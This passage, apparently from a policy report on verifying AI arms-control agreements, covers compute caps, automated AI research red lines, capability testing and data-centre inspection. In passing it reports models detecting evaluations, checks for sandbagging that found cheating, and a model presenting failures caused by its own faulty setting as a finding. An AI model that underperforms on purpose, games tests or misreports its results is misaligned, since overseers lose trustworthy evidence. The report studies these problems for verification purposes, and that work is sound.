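| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence above 10¹⁷ FLOP a second, ban above 10¹⁹ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence above 10¹⁸ FLOP a second, ban above 10²⁰ |

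The strictest proposed ban sets its limit on training compute a thousand times lower than the two loosest do. Each limit is partly a guess because, as Scher and colleagues admit, nobody knows how much training would produce particularly dangerous abilities.

Like the limits on Iran's centrifuges, the speed limits determine breakout time. A cluster at Miotti's limit of 10¹⁹ operations a second, about 10,000 H100s, would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. A cluster at Aguirre's limit would need about four months.

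### The draft treaty on superintelligence

Scher and colleagues want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, mainly because they expect it to escape human control. They say they "would prefer to limit training based on the capabilities of the trained system". But nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, and by the time the finished model can be tested, the danger already exists. They settle for limiting training compute because that measure is available beforehand.

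Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, states could train models below 10²² FLOP freely. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a state would have to hand over its training code, its data and an estimate of the compute, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Larger runs would be illegal. The ceiling is a third of the 3×10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025. Scher and colleagues chose it to leave a margin for better algorithms.

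The draft treaty would let states keep running the models they already had. By mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models above the compute ceiling and had published the weights of many of them, so no treaty could recall them all. The draft does ban further training of an existing model beyond 10²³ FLOP.

A cap on training compute is easier for an honest State A to accept than a limit on what its model may do, because State A could keep the model it has and would lose only a much better successor. The deal would get worse for State A over time if attackers outside the treaty improved and its defences did not.

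The draft also allows exceptions, including some for training runs above the ceiling. It names safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the treaty's technical body considers safe, but it does not name defence. Unauthorized development that breaks the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Nuclear safeguards make a similar presumption about unexplained shortfalls of uranium.

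As precedents for numerical caps, Scher and colleagues cite the 1922 tonnage limits on warships and the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. A compute cap would become outdated faster than those limits did. Developers can get a more capable model out of 10²⁴ FLOP every year, whereas a 150-kiloton explosion was as powerful in 1990 as in 1974.

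### How quickly a cap goes out of date

If training becomes *g* times more efficient each year, then:

*compute needed after t years = compute needed today ÷ gᵗ*

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that training efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 1.7×10²⁵ in a year and 2.8×10²⁴ in two. After about 15 months, a developer could match today's model without exceeding a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP.

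The rate is uncertain, but the result is similar across most of the plausible range:

| Efficiency gain per year | Needed in one year | Needed in two years | 10²⁵ cap overtaken after | 10²⁴ cap overtaken after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 5×10²⁵ | 2.5×10²⁵ | 40 months | 80 months |
| 3× | 3.3×10²⁵ | 1.1×10²⁵ | 25 months | 50 months |
| 6× | 1.7×10²⁵ | 2.8×10²⁴ | 15 months | 31 months |
| 10× | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 12 months | 24 months |

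The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year for improvements in training efficiency, and the draft treaty assumes three. A second method in Ho and colleagues' paper produced estimates from 2 to 400 times, with a median of about 10, but they consider it quite unreliable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models in which the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. At that rate, a cap of 10²⁵ operations would last about 28 months, or between 15 months and four years within the study's margin of error. By comparison, nobody expected the physics of enrichment to change during the 15 years that Iran's limits on enrichment level and stockpile were supposed to last.

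Algorithmic progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A rival might get no warning of the next jump. Under an equal cap, the side with better algorithms would still get a better model from the same number of operations. The two sides would compete over algorithms instead of data centres, and satellites can only see the data centres.

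The highest thresholds may already be too high to cover some frontier models. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that the company had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and often far less, to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). Biden's reporting rule would not have covered these models. The two treaty proposals with caps of 10²⁷ FLOP would have allowed them, but required a licence for any above 10²⁵.

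*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called this very bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's statement covers only "most" of its models, so the strongest may have used more, and that the outcome depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require. Nesov is right that the figures don't settle the matter. But McCandlish also said that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models. State B could likewise overestimate State A's compute when counting its chips from orbit.

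A training cap also does not limit the compute used for inference. Models often give better answers when they can use more compute on each problem. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a rough estimate that 10 to 100 times more training compute can cut inference compute by a factor of ten. A state that had reached its training cap could make the opposite trade, running its model for longer to make up part of the shortfall.

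State A could also switch its chips to running thousands of copies of a permitted model on AI research, which would not break a training cap. Scher and colleagues concede that once a model can do much of that research, governments would have to control inference too, which would be more invasive.

States could respond by lowering the cap every year, but a lower cap can be broken with fewer chips, which makes violations harder to detect. Scher and Thiergart (2025) calculate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that if efficiency triples every year, a job that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need only about 1,000 in 2024. The table below combines the formula for training compute with Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions of sites of different sizes.

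| Cap | H100s that could break it in eight months | What the site looks like |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 10,000 | Unusually large water-cooling equipment for its size, mostly detectable by satellite |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Koopmanschap and Barten's figure for what satellites can find is based on a single study of public images, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. They could also trace the chips by other means, such as sales records and informants. But if a cap were low enough to restrain a rival for several years, the rival could still break it in an ordinary-looking building.

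### Weapons below every threshold

Some military AI is so small that no plausible compute cap would affect it. Gupta and Reddie report that Ukraine's armed forces use models with a few million parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models. These models run on Nvidia Jetson Orins, small computers about one-fourteenth as powerful as an Nvidia H200 data-centre chip. Gupta and Reddie also describe Zhousidun, a Chinese image dataset for training a model to find the radars and missile components on American and allied destroyers.

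Some limits can also fail to prevent the training of larger models. Chinese companies trained Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek-R1 on chips that complied with American export controls. This is stronger evidence against limits on the performance of individual chips than against limits on total training compute. By the draft treaty's figures, training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4×10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold but four times the draft's ceiling.

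How much small models matter depends on the danger that rivals want to prevent. Nobody proposes to sabotage a data centre over a drone's targeting software, so a rule may be right to ignore such software. Gupta and Reddie argue, however, that cheap weapons guided by simple models can destroy ships and aircraft worth many times more, and that this threatens the United States in particular because it relies on aircraft carriers and advanced fighters. If they are right, a treaty on giant training runs would miss the AI most likely to change the balance of power. Their examples show that small models are useful in battle, but not that one state could gain a lasting lead from them, since a rival can copy cheap systems too.

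Gupta and Reddie also argue that compute thresholds drift from their original purpose. Biden's order cited the risk that AI would help people make weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks, but its rule applied above a set number of training operations. No official document defined the "weaponization" that the threshold was meant to prevent. When the Commerce Department dropped the diffusion framework, it cited burdens on American industry and damage to diplomacy but did not address whether the danger had changed. In December 2025, the Trump administration allowed sales of H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. By then, Gupta and Reddie argue, the debate had become a negotiation over industrial advantage.

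A new administration with different priorities might have reversed the rules anyway. The Iran deal had a clear goal and limits derived from it, and Trump still withdrew. But if the parties to a treaty never agree on what a threshold is supposed to prevent, neither can show that a proposed change defeats its purpose.

### A definition that joins intent and capability

Gupta and Reddie count an AI system as weaponized if someone intentionally uses it to do harm, whether physical, digital or psychological, or to gain a decisive and one-sided edge over an opponent in a conflict. A system also counts if it has the "objective immediate capability" to do either, and giving someone else material help is enough. Gupta and Reddie borrow this approach from the laws of war, in which a weapon's effects and foreseeable use matter more than its mechanism.

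Either purpose or capability is enough to meet the definition. Deliberate misuse counts even if the system's capabilities are modest. A system that can design new pathogens or produce working attacks on unknown software flaws counts whatever its developer intends, because intent is hard to prove and proof comes too late for prevention. The system must already have the capability or need only trivial modification to gain it, so a model that monitors crops and would need substantial retraining to recognize military targets falls outside the definition.

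The definition covers almost everything State A's model can do. The model counts as weaponized because it can find software flaws, whatever A does with it. The image analysis counts if it would let A destroy B's missile launchers, and the planning counts if it gives A a decisive advantage. Gupta and Reddie wrote the definition for regulators who must decide which technology to control, and it may serve them well. It offers little help to rivals, who need to know which weaponized systems they can tolerate. The definition is also inconsistent about whether purpose matters. Gupta and Reddie would exclude a large model "used for benign purposes" where no credible misuse scenario exists, so classification again depends partly on use.

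Rivals would find both intent and capability hard to verify. Disputes over intent would repeat those over the Krasnoyarsk radar and American biodefence, with fewer outward signs as evidence. To assess capability, Gupta and Reddie propose regularly updated tests, such as timing how quickly a model finds and exploits software flaws. A US standards agency would design the tests, and developers would submit their models to a secure American computing facility. An American company might accept that arrangement, but the Chinese armed forces would not, nor would the Pentagon send its models to Beijing. Small targeting models would be the hardest to check, because a state could load new ones onto thousands of drones without any visible sign.

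Part of the scheme could still work between rivals. Gupta and Reddie want governments to treat compute thresholds as "downstream instruments" and adjust them when tests show that a dangerous task needs less hardware than before. State B could run such tests on its own models, without access to State A's, and learn roughly how much compute the task takes. It would then know whether the agreed cap was still low enough, at least for the methods it had discovered.

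### A cap for armed forces only

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* proposes compute limits for military AI alone. Limits on all general-purpose models are contentious because of their effects on innovation, privacy and economic competition, and a narrower rule would avoid much of that opposition. The proposal depends on the hypothesis that compute correlates more closely with specific risks in military systems than in AI generally. Nobody has tested this, and the paper calls for research on autonomous weapons, tactical decisions and strategic planning. Ukraine's small models are evidence against the hypothesis for targeting, though it could still hold for planning.

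Applying the cap would require deciding which models are military. The paper's definition covers any system that a state's armed forces develop, operate or use. A model could therefore become military after training, for example if a company trains it with 10²⁶ FLOP and the army later buys access. A strict reading would bring most leading commercial models under the cap, since defence contractors already have partnerships with AI companies. If the cap covered only models that the armed forces train themselves, a government could avoid the cap by having a company do the training.

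The ABM Treaty's exemption for space-tracking radars had the same weakness. The paper itself lists the difficulty of telling civilian from military AI as one obstacle to verification.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes slowing AI progress by limiting the share of computing power that a company spends on making models more capable, for example from 66 percent to 20 percent. The limit is numerical, but it raises a similar problem because someone has to classify every computing job as capabilities work or something else. Dean and Larsen think that thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent, even if companies tried to cheat. Auditors inside a company would have access that a rival government lacks.

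### The case against counting

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject the whole approach in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute. They call it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap. They see AI as a general-purpose technology, and competition over it as a contest of industrial strength. The same model can write a legal brief, draft a fraudulent email and help design a protein on the same day, with "no inspectable change in inventory". They add that China would cheat while American courts made the United States comply. According to the paper's endnote, the AI model Claude largely wrote the category-error argument, from ideas developed in conversation with one of the two.

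The example of the versatile model is a strong objection to rules about use but a weaker one to a cap on training, which applies before the model writes anything and regardless of what it writes later. Dodge and Hochberg respond that computing hours, model weights and engineering talent are hard to inspect or cap. Yet their own policy of denying China chips, manufacturing tools and access to cloud computing also requires knowing where the hardware goes. They acknowledge that enforcement has been leaky. In February 2025, for example, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted chips.

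Export controls have one practical advantage over a treaty cap. A government can refuse to sell chips without seeing inside a rival's data centre, whereas a cap requires some way to check what the rival does with the chips it has. But export controls are meant to preserve an American lead, which is what China fears. They give China no reason to accept limits of its own and no assurance about American projects.

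### How defenders of thresholds reply

The most common defence of compute thresholds is that they are only a first filter. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that a threshold should identify models that need closer scrutiny through notification, tests and risk assessments, and that the results should determine what the developer must do. They expect regulators to update the threshold and combine it with other measures. This answers much of the criticism of domestic rules, but it helps less between rival states because State A would refuse the closer scrutiny.

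Regulators and arms controllers may also need to move a compute threshold in opposite directions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models. Kumar and Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either cope with large numbers of models or raise the threshold. A treaty meant to keep a dangerous capability out of reach would have to lower the threshold.

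Scher and colleagues would rather slow algorithmic progress, so that the cap stays useful for longer. Their draft treaty bans research that advances towards superintelligence or makes verification harder, and allows monitored training runs to use only approved methods. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, few enough to watch through interviews, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. But the Soviet biological weapons programme was about as large, and it took a defector to expose it. Automated research would also leave inspectors with far fewer people to interview.

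Another option is to cap a measurement that already reflects better algorithms. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a score for how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's reply, welcomes the idea but points out that the score misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches it to solve problems and write code. A rival also can't observe the score from outside, although it can observe a large data centre.

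Defenders can also accept that a cap will expire and value the time it provides. Even 15 months would give governments longer to negotiate than the year of warning that the Iran deal was meant to provide. Under the draft treaty, the head of its technical body could change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Either country could block a lower cap, and a state that had secretly found a more efficient way to train its models would have the strongest reason to do so.

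## Capability tests and the line at automated AI research

Compute caps go out of date because developers keep finding ways to build more capable AI with the same number of operations. A limit on what AI can do, or on what it is doing, would not go out of date for this reason. The best-known example of such a limit comes from a post by Dan Hendrycks, quoted in MIRI's critique of MAIM, and concerns "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research". Hendrycks considered this the most credible path to superintelligence and expected it to take months, during which rivals could detect and sabotage the fleet.

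### Ability and activity

The example involves both a capability, AIs that can do research without people, and an activity, setting thousands of them to work on that research. A treaty could limit the two separately. State A could own a capable model and still respect the line by using the model for other work.

A ban on owning such a model could deprive A of its network defence, as any low capability ceiling would. A ban on running the fleet would restrict A much less but give B almost no warning of a violation, because A would only have to reassign its chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) uses both approaches in turn. Governments would first try to stop anyone from building AI that can automate restricted research, and then to stop such AI from spreading. Under most plausible agreements, a violator would need both the model's weights and unmonitored chips. Two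 leading powers may soon each have the weights, which would leave only the chips to control.

Hendrycks's line applies whatever purpose A declares. Thousands of AIs designing their successors would cross it whether A wanted new medicines or a new air force. Hendrycks and Khoja have a good reason for ignoring purpose. People would supervise such research so little that even a well-meaning state could lose control of what it produced, and its allies would have cause for alarm. A promise of peaceful use wouldn't remove that danger. B would also avoid a dispute about A's purpose like the one over the Krasnoyarsk radar.

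The two sides could still argue about definitions. Hendrycks and Khoja mean "fully autonomous" research, as distinct from the AI-assisted research that companies do today. A researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* pointed out that the term self-improvement is vague, since even a better compiler (the program that translates source code into machine code) might count. A could also easily get around the word "fully" by keeping one employee to approve each experiment, and its research might still go almost as fast.

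### Does the line come too late?

In MIRI's April 2025 critique, David Abecassis objected that a state that reacted to the deployment of automated researchers would be acting as late as it possibly could. Hendrycks and Khoja replied in September that most projections put months to years between automated research and superintelligence, which would give rivals plenty of time to disrupt development.

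Nobody has yet run such a fleet, so neither side has direct evidence. The best indication of the current pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026), though a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old one would not have surprised them. They tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the increase to AI.

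The estimate is fragile, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks and falling to 1.4 when other companies' models are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). But METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, so a rival that counted only data centres would probably have missed it.

The effect of faster research on B's warning time is easy to work out:

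*time needed = time needed at the ordinary pace ÷ speed-up*

Suppose A is two years of ordinary progress away from a decisive advantage. The table below shows how long A would need at different speeds. It also shows how much ordinary progress A would make in 24 days, the longest Iran could delay access to a suspicious site under the 2015 deal.

| Speed-up | Time A needs | Ordinary progress made in 24 days |
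|---|---|---|
| 2× | 12 months | 7 weeks |
| 5× | 5 months | 4 months |
| 10× | 10 weeks | 8 months |
| 20× | 5 weeks | 16 months |

The reply about timing is sound at low speeds. At high speeds, B might still have time to bomb a data centre but not to ask for an inspection and argue about the answer. That would be bad for MAIM, which was meant to have covert sabotage and negotiation come well before air strikes. Nobody knows how much a fleet would speed up research, or whether two years is the right distance.

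Governments may also have little time to agree on the line. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI that builds better AI.) An extrapolation that steep could easily be wrong by a year or two, but arms control talks have often taken longer than that.

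### A line that nobody notices crossing

Abecassis also expected AI's usefulness to researchers to increase smoothly, with no moment at which a rival could justify an attack. The evidence from 2026 supports him, because well-informed people couldn't agree on whether Anthropic had reached its thresholds for faster research, even though the company had written them itself.

In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". By Brinsa's account, its private estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models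 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". These people were on good terms and could read the threshold in writing, whereas two rival defence ministries would have neither advantage.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a red line can be imprecise, as the American line on cyberattacks is, though they agree that a threshold like "AGI" would be too vague to influence anyone. They add that if talks fail to make a line clear, a rival will learn from the first acts of sabotage that it has crossed one. But the rival could only learn from the sabotage if it knew which of its projects had provoked the attack. A state whose research had sped up gradually for two years would have trouble telling what the saboteur wanted it to undo.

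The line could also miss the danger altogether. If AI doubles the speed of A's research and does nothing for B's, A gains a year on B every year, even with its human researchers still in charge. METR (2026) raised a similar problem in May, when it found that an earlier Anthropic report had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report overlooked the possibility of a substantial speed-up before full automation. B could try to limit the speed-up instead, but it would then have to measure it, and even with the company's help METR could only place it between 1.3x and 3x.

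### Research skill as a by-product

Abecassis also argued that a developer can build a model capable of AI research without aiming to. A model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research, which consists largely of programming. The models of 2026 fit this description. Latent Space reported that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra as a general product in September, Jakub Pachocki called it the automated AI research intern he had been waiting for. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) scored new models on 206 tasks from fields that include law, finance, cybersecurity and recursive self-improvement. They tested the same general-purpose models in every field because nobody sells a separate model for improving AI.

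A ceiling on research ability would therefore limit almost everything else a state wants from its models. This objection is weaker against a ban on running the fleet, since A could build the better programmer and still employ people to do its AI research. But B would then need to monitor what A's machines were doing, because testing the model would not reveal how A was using it.

Models can also improve after a test, when developers give them better tools, train them further or let them work longer on each problem. Even the developers can't fully predict the results. Hendrycks and Khoja don't answer this point directly. Computing power alone can make a large difference. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, guesses that AI companies run their models with roughly 10,000 times more computing power than the public does. B also can't rely on A to train its model to refuse forbidden research,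 because anyone with the weights can undo such training cheaply, as *Demonstrating Restraint* notes.

### Earlier lines and the price of transparency

Hendrycks and Khoja concede that automated research might be too close to superintelligence to serve as a red line. In that case, they argue, MAIM's inspections and other transparency measures would let states commit to earlier lines with wider safety margins. Abecassis also wants earlier lines, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, and accepts that the world would wait longer for some of AI's benefits.

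The two sides also differ less than they seem to about what sabotage can achieve. In the war games Abecassis had seen, American and Chinese sabotage slowed both countries' AI projects but never stopped them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise considers it implausible that deterrence would halt progress for good, but counts a slowdown on both sides as a benefit. Hendrycks and Khoja ask only that MAIM delay destabilizing projects for some years, until states can move to something easier to verify. The two sides disagree mainly about whether transparency will come in time.

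METR's work at Anthropic is encouraging because it shows that a leading developer will open sensitive records to outsiders. But Anthropic controlled what METR could publish and redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR at least saw that evidence before Anthropic redacted it. State A would have the same reason to hide such evidence from the inspectors of its rival, B, because the measurements that would best show how fast A is moving would also help B catch up.

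### How a capability test works

A tester who wants to know what a model can do gives it tasks and scores the results. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a METR paper, describes one of the most widely used methods. Testers first time skilled people on a set of tasks. They then let the model attempt the same tasks and find the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. This length is the model's time horizon. The success rate falls along a curve that looks roughly like this:

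*chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)*

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *b* is how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1, a model with a four-hour horizon would complete 80 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of sixteen-hour tasks.

A treaty could in principle ban models with a horizon above some number of hours. But testers have to find people who can do the long tasks and pay them for their time, so testing is expensive at the task lengths where a limit would apply. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

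Another kind of test measures how much a model helps people. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This measure is closer to what rivals fear than a benchmark score is, but the study was a pilot with a single task. It also compared the two models only with each other, so it doesn't show how much either one helps compared with working without AI.

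### Why a rival would distrust the result

Companies normally want high scores, so testers worry most about exaggeration. Under a capability limit, State A would want a low score and could easily get one by handing over a weaker version of the model, giving it poor tools or cutting short its reasoning time. State B would want proof that A's model lacks an ability. Tests are worst at providing that kind of proof, because a high score proves that a model can do something, but a low score may only mean that nobody tried very hard to get a better one.

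A also decides which models B gets to see. METR worked from records and interviews at Anthropic, and neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, which mattered most. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still have argued that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. Scores for the internal models made that argument untenable. A foreign government that tested every model on sale would have had only the public models to go on.

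A test can mislead even if the model's owner is honest, because models sometimes recognize that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. In 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5, METR had another AI review the model's written reasoning for signs that it was underperforming on purpose. In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR considered deliberate underperformance unlikely, though the review also found many cases of cheating. METR's confidence rested partly on OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions about the test. METR could reasonably rely on those answers, but B would have little reason to accept similar ones from A's defence ministry.

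Honest and well-run tests can still disagree. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, breaks down Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one number. Epoch also grades models on work its own staff do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain that a score of 100 percent on this test would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

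| Test | OpenAI's model | Anthropic's model |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index | GPT-6 Astra: 166 | Fable 5.1: 164 |
| Epoch's index, software engineering only | GPT-6 Astra: 164 | Fable 5.1: 167 |
| Epoch's real work, October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra: 65% | Fable 5.1: 65% |
| Epoch's real work, November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra: 65% | Fable 5.2: 82% |

The two models in the November study score about the same on Epoch's index but differ by 17 points on a test of real work. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first on Kan and colleagues' benchmark, published the same month. If the models belonged to rival states, an analyst using the index would report parity, while one using the real-work test would report a clear lead for Anthropic's model. The real-work test is probably the better guide to automated research, because research involves many open-ended choices that benchmarks leave out. But people have to grade it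 against one organization's standards, and a state that disliked the result would challenge the graders.

None of the six models in the study met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. On research tasks, they tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. In an experiment in October, GPT-6 Astra had set a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It had then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was studying.

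On this evidence, the public models of November 2026 could not run a research programme alone and were still some way from Hendrycks's line. Yet METR found that AI had contributed to roughly doubling the pace of research at Anthropic. Both findings can be true because a model that makes many mistakes can still save time if people correct them. A test of full automation would therefore be a poor measure of the speed of research.

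### Fearon's objection

The effort assumes that a state with automated research could overpower its rivals. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, RAND, 2025). Nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Fearon argues that to escape that threat, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed all the enemy's nuclear weapons or a near-perfect defence against them, and that even very capable AI is unlikely to provide either.

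A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons almost simultaneously. AI could help with the search, but the attack would also depend on thousands of sensors, missiles and people working as planned, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. If a strike had 1,000 independent steps and each worked 99.9 percent of the time, all of them would work in only about 37 percent of attempts. The defender could lower those odds with cheap decoys. It could also protect its command systems from hacking by disconnecting them from outside networks and using codes printed on paper.

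Fearon thinks a perfect defence would be even harder to achieve. The enemy could use more missiles, make them change course unpredictably, or deliver warheads another way. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences can't stop, and a desperate state could smuggle bombs into its rival's cities. Better AI would also take time to have an effect, because factories would have to be built and armed forces retrained. On economic strength, Fearon points to North Korea, whose few warheads make an invasion far too dangerous even though its economy is tiny beside America's.

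Hendrycks and Khoja expect superhuman AI scientists to produce new weapons faster than rivals can respond. Fearon's answer is strong where the attacker has to build a lot of hardware, because the defender can see some of the buildup and use the same years to prepare. It is weaker for cyberattacks, which need no factories. Fearon doesn't know whether one side could disable the other's military networks while protecting its own, and accepts that doing so could greatly help a conventional attack. He also sets aside the risk that states lose control of AI, which is one of the main reasons Hendrycks and Khoja give for their red line.

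### What to limit if Fearon is right

If a lead in AI wouldn't let A defeat a nuclear-armed B, B has much less reason to sabotage A's research, and bombing A's data centres could start the war that B wants to avoid. A general limit on capability would also be harder to justify, because it would protect B from a danger that B's submarines already deter.

Limits on particular weapons would make more sense. Fearon admits that AI could improve the odds of a first strike against today's forces, and that the resulting arms race would be costly and risky. Two nuclear powers could reduce that risk by limiting what a first strike or a national defence would need, such as large numbers of interceptors or sensor networks for tracking submarines. Much of this is hardware that satellites and other sensors can find, whatever software runs on it. The ABM Treaty limited radars for the same reason. Satellites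 and sensors would not detect hacking tools aimed at nuclear command systems.

Nuclear deterrence does not protect a state that has neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally, and such a state could still lose a war to an opponent with better AI. Fearon also thinks AI-guided targeting could help an attacker seize disputed territory. He gives the example of a Chinese attempt to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Restrictions on where states deploy such weapons would address that danger more directly than a limit on how capable their models may be.

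Some capability limits would survive, but their purpose would be to stop individuals and small groups from using AI to make biological or chemical weapons, which is what Fearon worries about most. The United States and China could both want to keep models with expert knowledge of virology away from the public, and neither would have to inspect the other's defence ministry to do so. Fearon expects even this to be extremely difficult, because the same knowledge is useful in medicine.

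Fearon's argument can reassure a government only if that government believes it. Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection, warns that leaders may attack because they fear a rival is close to a disarming first strike, even if such a strike is unrealistic. B's generals might accept every step of the argument about submarines and decoys and still be unwilling to risk the country's survival on it. A limit on automated research could then have some value as reassurance, if B could verify it.

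## Inspecting data centres to learn what a model is used for

Before State B could rely on any limit on State A's AI, it would have to learn something about what happens inside A's data centres. It might ask how much computing the chips do, whether they are training a model or running one (inference), and what the work is for. Engineers can put useful bounds on the amount of computing and are getting better at telling training from inference, but they have hardly any way to establish what the work is for.

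*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits the checking into two tasks. The inspecting party has to confirm that the other party's declared work is what it claims to be and follows the rules. It also has to confirm that the other party isn't doing undeclared work, in known or hidden data centres. Because a cheat needs to get past only one check, the system is about as strong as its weakest one. The paper's methods cover work that occupies thousands of AI chips for months, and most would miss anything much smaller.

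| Method | Amount of computing | Training or inference | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | An upper limit | No | No | Possible now, given access to the sites |
| Power meters | A loose limit | Usually | No | Tested on single chips and in simulations |
| Network limits and taps | No | Yes | No | Limits need small changes to existing equipment; taps are mostly designs |
| Signed records | Yes, if complete | Yes | Only what the owner declares | Some chips have the features, but a state could probably defeat them |
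| Re-running samples | Confirms the records | Yes | No | Research |
| AI inspector that reports a verdict | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Research, with a few related pilots |

### Counting chips

Inspectors make an inventory by counting the AI chips in each declared data centre, then install cameras and return to check that no chips have been removed. Scher and Thiergart judge in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that governments could start this immediately, since it needs little more than access to the buildings. Chips could also report their own location, which inspectors could check by timing how long the chips' signals take to reach servers around the world. The chips would need better protection, because anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

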